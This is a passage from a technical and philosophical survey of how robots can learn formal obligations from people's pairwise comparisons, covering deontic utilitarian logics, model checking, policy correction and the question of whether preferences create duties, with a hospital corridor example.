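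The same bonus can also remove obligations that DAU derives. In the original version with chance, h1, h3 and h4 are on time. Adding 3.0 to each makes giving way worth 4.0 or 0.5 and going ahead worth 3.0 or 1.0. Neither action dominates, so the robot loses its obligation to spare the patient, although no respondent has changed their mind about how to treat patients. A designer can avoid this by keeping the value of the task separate from the values people express about conduct, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas did with the drone and the playground.

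Constraints are not always preferable. Most people would want a robot carrying a defibrillator to go ahead even if a patient had to step aside. If the corridor is so narrow that every action inconveniences someone, a strict constraint rules out every action. The designer could write exceptions for emergencies and narrow corridors, but would have to think of them in advance.

Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints*, built this distinction into a robot that sets a table. Setting the table is a hard constraint, which every plan must satisfy. The user's preferences are soft constraints, which the user would like the plan to satisfy but does not require. They concern whether cupboards end up open or closed, how many cupboards the robot operates, and the order in which it does its jobs. Users compare ten pairs of executions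 and can answer that they have no preference. From these comparisons, a neural network predicts the user's preference on each of the three matters, and a planning program can use the predictions to choose the robot's actions.

Narcomey and colleagues tested their models on simulated answers, not real users. They simulated more than 2.6 million sets of answers and counted a prediction as correct only if it got all three preferences right. With error-free answers, their best neural network was right 72% of the time, while a simple method that chose at random among the preferences that fit every answer was right 90% of the time. At a noise level the researchers describe as typical, the simple method's accuracy fell to 7%, because a single wrong answer can rule out the user's true preferences. The best neural network handled errors better but was still right only 22% of the time.

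The table-setting robot treats its task as fixed and everything it learns from people as optional. This is reasonable for cupboard doors, but a hospital robot designed this way would always put deliveries ahead of patients' comfort. Karagulle and colleagues instead treat the traffic rules as fixed and learn preferences within them. Neither approach allows people's comparisons to create a new hard constraint.

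Some later work kept the distinction but did not use comparisons. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints*, have a language model learn household preferences from instructions and the adjustments people make in daily life. They object that comparisons require so much data that the result reflects what people share rather than what one person wants. Learning what people share would be an advantage for a robot learning social norms.

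### Learning the constraint itself

Two papers from 2026 try to learn a constraint from comparisons. Neither produces a readable rule, but both help explain what the comparisons would have to contain.

A constraint needs a threshold as well as a ranking. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) considers limits on a robot's average cost, where cost measures how unsafe an execution is. Suppose four equally likely executions have costs of 0, 1, 2 and 17, and the average must not exceed 3. The true average is 5, so the robot breaks the constraint. A model that learned costs of 0, 1, 2 and 3 would rank the executions correctly, but its average would be 1.5, and the robot would wrongly be classified as safe.

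The Bradley–Terry model infers how much worse one execution is than another from the size of the majority that prefers the better one. But a difference of 5 already means that more than 99% of respondents agree, so a difference of 15 looks almost the same, and the data give little evidence that the last execution is much worse than the others. This is a problem for accidents, which tend to have a few very large costs. Li and colleagues point out that a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to get into further trouble. They argue that the Bradley–Terry model tends to miss these extreme costs and therefore underestimates the average cost.

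To remedy this, they first ask people to label each execution as safe or unsafe. They treat each label as a comparison between that execution and an imaginary one exactly on the threshold. Such labels would also help in the corridor, where comparisons alone cannot determine where zero should be. If respondents called h3 acceptable and h4 unacceptable, the threshold would lie between h3's value of 0 and h4's value of −2.0.

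Li and colleagues then push the estimated costs of unsafe executions further above the threshold. With the threshold set at zero, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the chance σ(C) that a respondent will label an execution with estimated cost C unsafe. The standard method trains the model to bring this chance as close to 1 as possible for every unsafe execution. At a cost of 3 it is already 0.95, so training does little to raise the cost further. Li and colleagues replace σ(C) with σ(C − δ), where the designer chooses a positive δ. If δ is 3, the same execution gets only 0.5, and training continues to raise its cost. They prove that this makes high estimated costs more common, and report that their method was safer and earned more reward than earlier ones on standard simulated tasks. The proof shows that the estimates move in the right direction, but not that they reach the right values, which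 depends partly on δ.

A limit on average cost is also weaker than a rule that the robot must never break. No delivery bonus allows the robot to exceed the limit, but careful executions can offset careless ones. A robot could make one patient step aside and stay within the limit by treating the next nine well.

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, ask when a penalty is large enough to work like a constraint. They assume that people want different things from a robot but all dislike the same unsafe actions. Suppose a person's own goals can change an execution's value by at most R per step, up or down. Over L steps, those goals can make one execution at most 2LR better than another. If the penalty for an unsafe action is larger than 2LR, everyone will prefer any safe execution to any unsafe one.

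In the corridor, if each step can add or subtract up to 0.5 and a delivery takes 20 steps, the penalty must be more than 2 × 20 × 0.5 = 20. The inferred penalty of 2.0 is far too small, and a delivery twice as long would need a penalty of more than 40. In DAU, where histories never end, no finite penalty would be enough. Discounting would not solve this, because it also shrinks the penalty for a late offence.

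A penalty that was large enough in old tasks can fail in a new task that offers larger gains. This is one problem with learning a single reward from everyone's comparisons and adding it to the reward for the new task. Another is that the learned reward includes people's personal goals. Lin and Brown show this with a simulated runner. Most of the data came from people who wanted it to stand still, while others wanted it to run. The reward learned from their comparisons correctly favoured safe executions, but it also favoured standing still, which would hinder the robot in any new task that required movement.

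Their alternative is to learn a set of skills from the comparisons and let the robot choose among them using only the reward for the new task. If all the skills are safe, the robot cannot choose an unsafe one, however large the reward for doing so. In their tests, this greatly reduced unsafe behaviour but did not eliminate it. Because the method does not produce explicit rules, an engineer would have to infer from the skills what the robot will not do.

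### Taste, task quality and social norms

None of these comparison methods was tested on social norms. The driving study, the table-setting robot and the bee example dealt with personal taste, and the bee's supervisor was hypothetical. The Formula 1 study measured how well drivers performed a task, and the two 2026 papers were about safety limits. Related systems that write preferences as readable programs rely on demonstrations. *SYNAPSE*, for example, learns what a particular user considers a good place to pull over.

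In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did investigate social norms, but they inferred them from people's behaviour rather than from respondents' comparisons. They had 96 people play a game in which one player controlled a car and another a pedestrian at a crossing. Players lost points for changing speed and gained 50 for passing first. If they collided, the player controlling the car lost 100 points and the one controlling the pedestrian lost 150. The researchers sorted 3,456 rounds by the players' combined score and looked for what the successful rounds had in common. In those rounds, it was usually clear early on who would go first, one player claimed priority while the other yielded, and the player with the better starting position and speed tended to go first.

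Yang and colleagues turned these patterns into explicit principles for AI agents. When playing with people, an agent that used the principles scored nearly four times as much as a baseline strategy and 43% more than pairs of people. This is good evidence that the principles help agents coordinate in this game, but weaker evidence about what players owe one another, because the researchers' scoring system defined which rounds were successful.

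This difference matters in a hospital. When neither player had a better starting position or speed, the car still went first more often than the pedestrian, who had more to lose from a collision. A robot that applied this pattern in the corridor would expect a patient with a walking frame to give way to it, because the patient would be hurt more in a collision. The patient probably would give way, and the two would pass smoothly, but only because the patient was afraid of being hit.

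## Checking and correcting a robot against learned obligations

An engineer who has only a learned score can compare two executions, but can't easily work out from the numbers what the robot will always or never do. With a formal obligation, the engineer can ask two exact questions: whether the values inferred from respondents give the robot this obligation, and whether the robot's actual behaviour meets it. The answers can differ, for example if the respondents' values oblige the corridor robot to spare the patient but a controller trained for fast deliveries makes it go ahead anyway.

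Engineers can answer both questions by model checking, in which an algorithm determines whether every possible execution of a model satisfies a formula. Testing covers only the executions that someone has tried.

### Model checking for DAU

In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas present the first model checker for DAU. It takes a weighted automaton, a starting state and a formula, and works in two stages.

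The first stage finds the optimal actions. For each action available at the start, the algorithm builds a version of the automaton in which the robot must begin with that action, then computes the highest and lowest values of its executions. It discards any action whose highest value is below another action's lowest. Under the Bradley–Terry weights, executions that begin with giving way have values from 0.5 to 1.0, and those that begin with going ahead have values from −2.0 to 0, so the algorithm discards going ahead. In the second stage, an ordinary model checker tests whether every execution that begins with a remaining action satisfies the formula. No execution that begins with giving way makes the patient step aside, so the robot has the obligation.

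Since executions never end, the algorithm can't list them all. If an execution's value is that of its worst transition, the algorithm only needs to examine the automaton's loops and the paths into them, because every endless execution in a finite automaton eventually revisits a state. If the value is a discounted sum, the algorithm uses value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. The running time grows exponentially with the length of the formula but much more slowly with the size of the automaton, so the algorithm suits short norms and large models.

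The published algorithm compares whole ranges, so it fits the version of the corridor where the patient's behaviour is left to chance. It would miss an obligation that depends on the row-by-row comparison used when the patient is a second agent.

In their motorway study, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also checked a conditional version of the obligation never to collide: if no collision ever happens, the car ought to ensure that none does. The checker rejected this, although it sounds like a tautology. The condition limits which executions DAU compares, but the car's best actions still allow executions in which another driver causes a crash.

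They also checked whether the car was permitted to reach an exit within four steps, as an ambulance might need to. It was in the original model, but when they modified the model to make considerate cruising the best action, a car already on the motorway could lose this permission. Learned weights could have the same side effect, so a designer should list the permissions a robot must keep and recheck them whenever the weights change.

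### Unwelcome consequences of the RSS rules

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Intel's proposal for self-driving cars, has six rules. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translated four of them into DAU and left out the two they considered too vague.

One of the four is "Right-of-way is given, not taken". Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first translated it as an obligation on each car to ensure that either it does not proceed or everyone else gives way to it. Under this translation, a car that cannot help proceeding because it is sliding on a wet road ought to make everyone else give way. They thought this unreasonable and wrote instead that a car ought not to proceed if it lacks the right of way. However, "if you lack the right of way, do not proceed" is logically equivalent to "either do not proceed or have the right of way", so the same argument seems to apply to the replacement. They also noticed that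 traffic would stop if nobody took or gave the right of way, so they added an obligation on the cars as a group to give it to someone.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's more serious finding is that RSS allows a car to facilitate an accident. This follows from the principle that a car is responsible only for avoiding accidents between itself and other cars. For example, a driver who keeps braking for no reason may make the car behind brake too, so that a third car runs into it. They represent facilitating such an accident as deliberately seeing to it that the accident happens. A car refrains from this if it deliberately sees to it that it does not facilitate the accident. On their reading, RSS allows a car to refrain from refraining, which in the logic of deliberate action is equivalent to facilitating the accident.

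The derivation is valid, but a defender of RSS could dispute the translation. Repeated braking rarely guarantees a pile-up, and not being responsible for something is arguably different from having permission to do it. Even so, the formula shows what the disagreement is about, which the original equations of motion did not.

### Expected Act Utilitarianism

Because DAU ignores probabilities, it is a poor fit for reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. In 2022, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, in *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems*, introduced Expected Act Utilitarianism (EAU), which ranks actions in the same way as such a robot. It defines the quality of an action K as

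Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′) × max Q(K′),

where the sum covers the moments m′ that may follow K, and K′ ranges over the actions available at m′. In other words, the quality of an action is the average value of what may follow, assuming the agent then acts as well as it can. The agent ought to ensure whatever all its highest-quality actions guarantee. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that if the value of a history is a discounted sum of rewards, these are exactly the actions that reinforcement learning theory calls optimal. An EAU obligation therefore describes what a perfectly trained robot would be trying to achieve.

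EAU formulas can also include probabilities, as in the delivery drone's obligation to avoid the playground with a high probability.

The disadvantage for learned values is that their sizes now matter. Suppose again that only 45 of 100 respondents prefer h2 to h3, that the patient rests 90% of the time if the robot gives way, and that the patient has to step aside 30% of the time if it goes ahead. The two ways of fitting the weights then lead to opposite conclusions:

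| Fitting method | Expected value of giving way | Expected value of going ahead | What the robot ought to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | −0.08 | −0.6 | Give way |
| Inequalities with slack | −0.8 | −0.3 | Go ahead |

Under both methods, DAU would give no obligation to do either. EAU gives an obligation more often, but that obligation may depend on a statistical convention.

### Obligations that depend on a whole policy

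The original version of EAU considers only what the present action guarantees. Nothing a robot does as it leaves the pharmacy guarantees that it will give way in a corridor ten minutes later, because it will still be free to go ahead. So at the pharmacy it has no obligation to spare the patient, even if its best policy is to give way.

In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas add strategic obligations to cover such cases. An agent has a strategic obligation to ensure something if every optimal policy, followed throughout, ensures it. At the pharmacy, the robot could therefore have a strategic obligation to spare the patient in the corridor.

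To check for a strategic obligation, the algorithm finds an optimal policy by value iteration and deletes every action that the policy does not take. It then passes the remaining model to Storm, a program that checks formulas about probabilities. To check whether an existing robot meets the obligation, an engineer can use the robot's own policy instead of the optimal one.

If several policies are optimal, the algorithm uses a tie-breaking rule to pick one. This can produce obligations that the definition does not support. For example, if the two patients are in equal pain, the algorithm might pick the policy of going left and report that the robot ought to go left. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used a tie-breaking rule for simplicity and note that the algorithm could check all the optimal policies instead.

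They tested the method's speed on a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and more than 3 million transitions. For the seven formulas whose times they report, checking whether the cart had a strategic obligation took 21 to 25 seconds on an ordinary computer, and checking whether any policy could ensure the formula took 47 to 63 seconds. The formulas concerned the angle of the pole and the position of the cart, so the test shows that the method can handle a large model but doesn't show whether it can handle complicated norms.

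In a smaller test, the researchers checked a contrary-to-duty obligation on the delivery drone. They put a high reward on a checkpoint, which gave the drone an obligation to move there next with a probability of at least 0.7. They then forced it north, towards the playground, and confirmed that it now had an obligation to return to its starting point with a probability of at least 0.6.

### Correcting a policy

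If a policy fails the check, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's second algorithm adjusts the policy directly, without changing the rewards. For each state and action, it calculates how slightly increasing the chance of taking that action would affect the probability of meeting the obligation. It then makes the actions that raise this probability more likely.

Meeting the obligation usually reduces the reward, and they compared three ways of limiting the loss. The first tries mixtures of two policies, the one with the highest reward and the one most likely to meet the obligation. The second follows the average of two directions, one that improves compliance and one that increases reward. The third alternates, improving compliance while the probability of meeting the obligation is below the required level and increasing reward once it is above.

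They required the drone to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.75:

| Policy | Probability of avoiding the playground | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward, ignoring the obligation | Near 0 | 142 |
| Best mixture that meets the obligation | Near 1 | About 110 |
| Average of the two directions | Near 1 | Just under 110 |
| Alternating | About 0.75 | Almost 120 |

The alternating method earned more because it didn't make the drone more cautious than required. But its probability oscillated around 0.75, so a designer should check the final policy before using it.

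They then tried the alternating method on 24 random grids where the agent did not know the rewards in advance. The agent was obliged to avoid coins with a probability above 0.75, although each coin was worth 5 points. During training, a filter called a shield blocked any action that would violate the obligation. The probability that the learned policy would comply without the shield rose towards the required level but seems to have levelled off slightly below it. When the agent learned only to increase its reward, with the shield still in place, this probability fell below 0.2 on average, because the shield had kept the agent away from the coins and it had never learned to avoid them itself.

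Correcting the policy cannot make up for a poor model. In another test, the drone was allowed to fly over the playground only if it visited a checkpoint. Its state did not record whether it had already been there, so it could not change its route afterwards. As a result, the best policy that visited the checkpoint had an expected reward below 40.

### Restraining bolts

Another approach builds the norms into training. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) gives the robot its usual reward for the task and a second reward signal that penalizes it for violating a set of norms. It uses multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps different goals separate instead of adding them into one score from the start.

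A restraining bolt is a similar mechanism, named after the device that controls droids in *Star Wars*. The original version rewards an agent whenever it satisfies a formula of temporal logic. This causes trouble with conditional norms, as AIhub explains. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each step in which it satisfies "if a patient is near, give way", and 10 points for a delivery, which ends the run. In an empty corridor it satisfies the rule by doing nothing, so waiting for 20 steps earns it 20 points. Reducing the reward for compliance might stop the waiting but lead the robot to ignore the norm. In some settings, no choice of rewards avoids both problems.

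Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, therefore penalise violations instead of rewarding compliance, so the robot earns nothing for an empty corridor. But the designer still has to find the right penalties by trial and error and retrain the robot whenever the norms change.

*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) makes each norm a separate objective and lets the designer rank the norms. The method calculates how large each penalty must be for an optimal agent to violate the norms as little as possible, giving priority to the highest-ranked norm. The designer can also switch individual norms on and off.

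They tested it on a grid where an agent collected resources. The agent had to avoid dangerous areas and reach a market by a deadline, and the deadline took priority. The agent entered a dangerous area once because it could not otherwise leave its starting point. Later, it avoided a second dangerous area even though crossing it would have yielded more resources. This was correct under the ranking, but the guarantee applies only if the agent learns optimal behaviour, which is hard to ensure in a large environment. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler have since combined restraining bolts with deep reinforcement learning to handle more complex environments.

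The ranking itself could come from comparisons, since respondents can say which of two violations is worse.

### Filtering plans through legal rules

Norms can also filter a robot's plans while it is working. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, tested this on a simulated robot arm that pushed a cube across a 3×3 grid. The centre cell was forbidden. A yellow sign obliged the robot to take the cube to a checkpoint, where the sign turned green if the cube had not already passed through the centre. A green sign permitted the robot to use the centre. They wrote the rules in defeasible deontic logic, so the permission could override the ban.

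Before each push, a learned model predicted where the cube would end up, and the rules determined whether that position was legal. Waldner and colleagues compared three planners over 400 runs each:

| Planner | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that obeyed the ban on the centre cell |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the rules | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Adds a penalty for violations | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Discards violating actions | 66.2% | 65.5% |

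The filter greatly increased compliance, but about a third of its runs still broke the ban, mainly because the robot misjudged where the cube was or would go. When Waldner and colleagues supplied the true positions, compliance with the full set of rules rose from 64.7% to 93%. Treating the cube as slightly larger than it was, to allow for errors, raised compliance to 88.7%.

The same errors also triggered duties that did not apply. One rule required the robot to move the cube out of the centre if it had entered illegally. The robot applied this rule 129 times, but in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre. A hospital robot with a similar fault might keep apologising to patients it had not inconvenienced.

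Waldner and colleagues also found that the compliance rate depended on how they interpreted the ban. For the planner that discarded violating actions, the rate on the same runs was 65.5% if no part of the cube could cross the centre at any time, but 97.8% if the ban applied only to the cube's midpoint and only when the cube was at rest. An obligation to ensure that a patient "does not have to step aside" also needs interpretation, because an engineer has to decide whether leaning against the wall counts as stepping aside.

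### Validating a learned obligation

A model checker can prove that a model conforms to a formula, but it cannot detect that the formula is wrong or that the model leaves something out. Suppose 17 of the 62 respondents who preferred h2 to h3 did so only because the motor was noisy in the video of h3. Without the noise, 45 would have preferred h2, and under DAU the robot would have no obligation to spare the patient. The checker would still prove that the robot has this obligation, because the checker receives the weights and not the videos. If the model leaves out whether a patient has withdrawn consent, a care robot could pass every check and still give unwanted care.

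The designer can find some of these errors by keeping some comparisons out of the fitting and checking how often the fitted weights predict their answers correctly. But holding out a random selection of answers would not reveal the noisy motor, because those respondents would have heard it too. The designer needs new respondents and a new recording in which the motor is quiet. If 45 out of 100 new respondents preferred h2, the result would be 17 points below the predicted 62%. That gap is about three and a half standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance.

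The new pairs must also include violations. The held-out answers in Karagulle and colleagues' driving study were all about lawful drives, so they could not be used to measure how often the Bradley–Terry model favoured unlawful ones. To validate the obligation to spare the patient, a designer could vary the circumstances and show respondents pairs in which the robot meets the obligation in one execution and breaches it in the other. If respondents preferred the breach whenever the robot was carrying a defibrillator, the formula would need an exception.

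Respondents could also review the obligation itself if someone translated the formula into plain language and illustrated it with executions that comply and others that don't. They might spot an absurd duty that no pair of videos had revealed, such as the duty to take the busy route that resulted from fitting the weights with inequalities.

However, a robot can have thousands of obligations, most of them trivial. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's 2022 paper includes a tool for finding the ones worth reading. A person rates how interesting some obligations are, from 0 to 100, and the tool uses the ratings to search for others the person is likely to find interesting. In a pilot study, four computer science graduate students used it to examine an agent that had to cross a small grid without falling off a cliff. They gave the obligations the tool found an average rating of 66, compared with 13 for randomly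 chosen ones.

The students already knew formal logic, and they rated how interesting the obligations were, not whether they were right. The tool produced an obligation to ensure a better than 60% chance of reaching the goal. The agent would have met this obligation whatever it did first, even though it sounds important. Reviewers would therefore need to see what each obligation rules out, and a model checker can help by producing an execution that violates it. If no such execution exists, the obligation does not restrict the robot.

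## Whether a preference is evidence of an obligation

A model checker can prove that the respondents' values oblige the corridor robot to spare the patient. The proof assumes that people's preferences have some bearing on what a robot ought to do. The full argument is:

1. Respondents generally prefer the robot to give way.
2. So giving way is the robot's best action.
3. So the robot ought to give way.

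A critic can accept the statistics behind the first inference and the logic behind the second and still deny that the robot has such a duty.

### Do attitudes create duties?

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, point out that "values" can mean either what people happen to prefer or ethical principles they can defend with reasons. Surveys can measure preferences but can't justify principles. "Many people find deception to be unethical" describes people's views, whereas "lying is unethical" guides their actions. According to Kim and colleagues, no conclusion about what anyone ought to do follows validly from descriptions alone.

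We could make the corridor argument valid by adding a premise, such as "robots ought to do whatever most people prefer", but a survey can't justify that premise. It is also implausible. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to converse from people on Twitter, and when some of them sent it racist messages, it replied with racist messages of its own. Asking experts instead of the public wouldn't solve the problem, because studies have found that professional ethicists' intuitions are as vulnerable to bias as other people's.

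Olson makes a similar point about systems that learn norms purely from evidence about people: their output is ethical only if they "get lucky" with ethical inputs. He proposes giving them some basic moral norms as guard rails. In his dissertation, Olson calls the study of a population's norms descriptive ethics. He reserves "morality" for objective norms, which may conflict with a society's norms and may not exist in anyone's mind. By this classification, a formula learned from comparisons belongs to descriptive ethics, even if it contains the word "ought".

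The objection is weaker against social norms than against moral claims. People in Britain ought to drive on the left largely because other drivers do so and expect it of them. According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, a social norm exists when enough people know of a rule and prefer to follow it if others follow it and expect them to do the same. If she is right, people's attitudes are part of what makes a social norm exist.

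However, her account depends on what people expect of one another, and a comparison records only what a respondent prefers. A respondent may like robots to give way but believe that nobody expects them to. The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber developed a way to measure shared expectations, in which participants rate how socially appropriate an action is and earn money if their rating matches the most common one. Participants who want the money have to report what they think others consider appropriate, which may differ from their own opinion. A designer could ask about pairs of robot behaviours in the same way.

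Even if a norm exists, it doesn't follow that a robot ought to obey it. That conclusion needs a further premise, perhaps that robots ought to follow the norms people around them rely on, unless those norms are wrong. This premise is easier to defend than a duty to do whatever most people prefer, because a patient who expects robots to keep to the right may walk into one that doesn't.

Kim and colleagues propose using ethical principles to determine what must be true for a machine's plan to be ethical, and observation to determine whether it is true. They express principles of generalisation, autonomy and utility in logic, and derive from them a test proposition for each plan. The plan is ethical only if its test proposition is true. For example, suppose a principle forbids frightening patients to save a few seconds, and a robot plans to pass them at 50 centimetres. The test proposition might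 be that passing at this distance does not frighten patients. Patients' comparisons could help to test this, but it would be simpler to ask them whether they were frightened.

Other researchers have suggested letting a robot learn from observation within limits set by written ethical rules. Kim and colleagues object that if the robot learns norms, it is again deriving duties from attitudes, and if it learns only facts, those facts alone give it no duties. This objection is weaker for social norms. A robot can learn the fact that people in a place expect robots to keep to the right, and this fact creates a duty when combined with the principle that robots should follow norms people rely on.

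### Better is not the same as required

A nurse who stays after her shift to sit with a frightened patient does something good, but going home would not have breached her duty. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory. Respondents may similarly prefer that the robot give way and still think it is permitted to go ahead.

DAU cannot represent this view, because a robot cannot do better than its duty in this logic. Let A be the proposition that the robot takes one of its optimal actions. Every optimal action guarantees A, so the robot ought to ensure A, and any action that isn't optimal breaches this obligation. The only permitted actions are therefore optimal ones, none of which dominates another. Expected Act Utilitarianism also leaves no room to do better than duty, and it is stricter because all the permitted actions have exactly the same quality.

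This leads to excessive demands. Suppose the robot meets the patient in a corridor that is certainly wide enough for both. Going ahead can now lead only to h3, worth 0, while giving way still leads to h1 or h2, worth 1.0 or 0.5. Giving way dominates, so the robot ought to stop for every patient it meets, even though going ahead would inconvenience nobody. This duty is based on a preference of 62 respondents to 38, and none of the 62 said going ahead was wrong.

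The CP-nets paper assumes that a liberty expresses indifference. That assumption does not help here, because respondents are not indifferent between the robot's two actions but may still want to leave the robot free to choose.

One repair is to ask respondents which behaviours are unacceptable. The safe and unsafe labels in Li and colleagues' work set a threshold for costs, and similar labels could set one for duties. Suppose 100 respondents judge each history separately, and 98 find h1 acceptable, 91 h2, 86 h3, but only 14 h4. The designer could then require the robot to avoid any action that might turn out unacceptably if another action is sure to turn out acceptably.

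| Corridor | Going ahead may lead to | Under DAU | Under the threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | h3 or h4 | The robot must give way. | The robot must give way. |
| Wide | h3 only | The robot must give way. | The robot may go ahead, but giving way is better. |

The rule also makes the duty in the ordinary corridor more stable. Under DAU, the obligation disappeared when only 45 respondents preferred h2 to h3. Under the threshold rule, it remains as long as most respondents find a late delivery acceptable, whether or not they like it. But the rule does not solve the problem of rare events. If giving way might also block a porter with a bed, and respondents find that unacceptable, neither action is certain to have an acceptable outcome and the duty disappears.

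The philosopher Paul McNamara has developed a logic for this kind of distinction. In it, an agent must do whatever it does in all the acceptable alternatives. Some acceptable alternatives can be better than others, so an agent can do more than duty requires.

The threshold also has drawbacks. It depends on absolute judgements, which are less stable than comparisons, and the designer must decide how many respondents have to object before a behaviour counts as unacceptable.

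A designer could also measure how strongly people demand a behaviour. In preliminary research, Malle and colleagues found that people largely agree on how to order terms such as "suggested" and "required", or "frowned upon" and "forbidden". They propose a scale on which 0 means prohibited, 0.5 means optional and 1 means prescribed. If respondents put giving way at 0.6 in the wide corridor and 0.95 in the ordinary one, the designer could make it an obligation only in the ordinary one. But a weak demand still differs from no demand, because people mildly criticise someone who ignores a suggestion, whereas nobody criticises the nurse for going home.

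### What the question asks for

Respondents can answer "Which do you prefer?" without considering the robot's duties. A nurse waiting for the medicine may prefer h3 to h2 because she wants her delivery on time, and other respondents may favour whatever they are used to. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) objects that an ordinary reward function does not distinguish people's personal preferences from their community's norms. The weights that the 2021 method infers do not distinguish them either.

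People's preferences for themselves can differ greatly from what they think is right. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan reported that 76% of participants in one survey thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In other surveys, participants approved of such cars for other people but were reluctant to buy one themselves. A designer who asked participants which car they would rather ride in could easily conclude that the car is obliged to protect its passenger, though most participants would reject that as a moral rule.

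Asking "Which is more acceptable?" encourages respondents to set their own convenience aside, but it only ranks the two behaviours, and both may be acceptable or neither. Asking "Which ought it to do?" mentions duty, but people also use "ought" to give advice, as in "you ought to try the soup". The question also presupposes that the robot has a duty to do one or the other. It would be clearer to ask, "Must the robot give way here, or may it go ahead?"

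Small changes in vocabulary may not matter much. In *Wording Effects in Moral Judgments*, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) had people judge 15 scenarios, using different adjectives for different participants. Participants were only slightly more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy".

It matters more whether researchers ask people what to do or what to avoid. Malle, Rosen and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of everyday places and gave them a minute to list either what one is "supposed to do here" or what one is "not allowed to do here". The researchers then took the ten most common answers of each type for each of eight places. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 belonged to only one place, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions. Although deontic logic defines prohibitions in terms of obligations, a designer who asks only what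 is unacceptable may collect general rules, such as not hitting people, and miss those specific to a hospital corridor.

In a second study, 100 people judged whether listed actions were prescribed or prohibited in a place. They recognised the place's own prescriptions almost unanimously, but when shown prescriptions taken from other places, they rejected them only about half the time. Some of these prescriptions may have applied in both places. Even so, the result suggests that people will agree to duties they would not have mentioned themselves.

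Questions asked before and after an action can also give different results. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, gave people in the United States and Japan a story about a human or a robot in a coal mine. The agent could save four miners on a runaway train by opening a chute, but a fifth miner would fall through it and die. Participants first said whether opening the chute was morally permissible. They then learned what the agent had done and rated how much blame it deserved.

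Participants were almost evenly divided on whether opening the chute was permissible, with 55.7% of Americans and 44.7% of Japanese saying it was. Yet they gave an average blame rating of 41.8 to agents that opened the chute and 18.8 to agents that did not. A designer who looked only at the blame ratings might well infer a prohibition, even though the permissibility judgements show no agreement on one.

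Komatsu and colleagues explain that when people assign blame, they consider the norm as well as whether the agent acted intentionally, whether it could have prevented the violation and what reasons it had. People who compare two finished robot behaviours are also judging after the event, so their answers may be closer to blame than to a statement of the norm. A designer could reduce this problem by stopping each video just before the robot acts and asking what it must, may or must not do next.

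### Reasons and the spirit of a norm

Two respondents can give identical answers for different reasons. One may want the robot to give way because the patient is frail, and the other because people should take priority over machines. They would disagree about a robot that met a healthy visitor, but a study that showed only patients would not reveal their disagreement.

Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (2023), argue that competent people understand what a norm is for and adjust when circumstances change. They describe a delivery robot in Pittsburgh that waited for the light in the dropped kerb at a crossing, so a person in a wheelchair could not get off the road. The robot followed the norm against crossing too early but ignored an implicit limit on it, that one shouldn't wait in the only place where someone else can pass. Similarly, a hospital robot should respond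 when a visitor greets it, but not by stopping in the middle of a busy corridor.

The corridor robot could make the same kind of mistake. If its designer describes giving way as halting, it might halt in a doorway that the patient needs to get through. Arnold and Scheutz point out that data on praise and blame need not reveal why people enforced a norm in one case and not in another. Comparisons have the same limitation, since the weights might show that people like the robot to halt, but not that they like this because it lets the patient pass.

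A designer can recover some of the respondents' reasons by varying one circumstance at a time. Replacing the patient with a healthy visitor would separate the respondents who care about frailty from those who put people before machines. Moving the robot into a doorway would show that a robot can halt without giving way. But the designer has to think of these variations, and Arnold and Scheutz use their examples to argue that nobody can anticipate every circumstance.

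Researchers can also ask people for their reasons. Komatsu and colleagues had participants type an explanation after each judgement, and in their first experiment only 45 of 548 participants gave a meaningless or irrelevant explanation, or none. Explanations can also expose errors, such as answers that were really about the noisy motor. But people can't always explain their judgements, and some of the reasons they give may be made up afterwards.

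In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences fail to capture the rich meaning of human values. They add that some values may be incommensurable, which a single scale of utility does not allow for. In their view, an AI system should meet standards that suit its social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in them. For a hospital robot, that would mean asking patients, nurses and porters what a good delivery robot does.

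Having the people concerned agree on duties directly would answer the objection that preferences are not duties. But they would have to put the duties into words, and the 2021 method was meant for norms that people can't easily articulate. The two approaches could work together. People at a hospital might agree that robots must not crowd patients, and then use comparisons to find out how close is too close.

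### Are a robot's norms the same as a person's?

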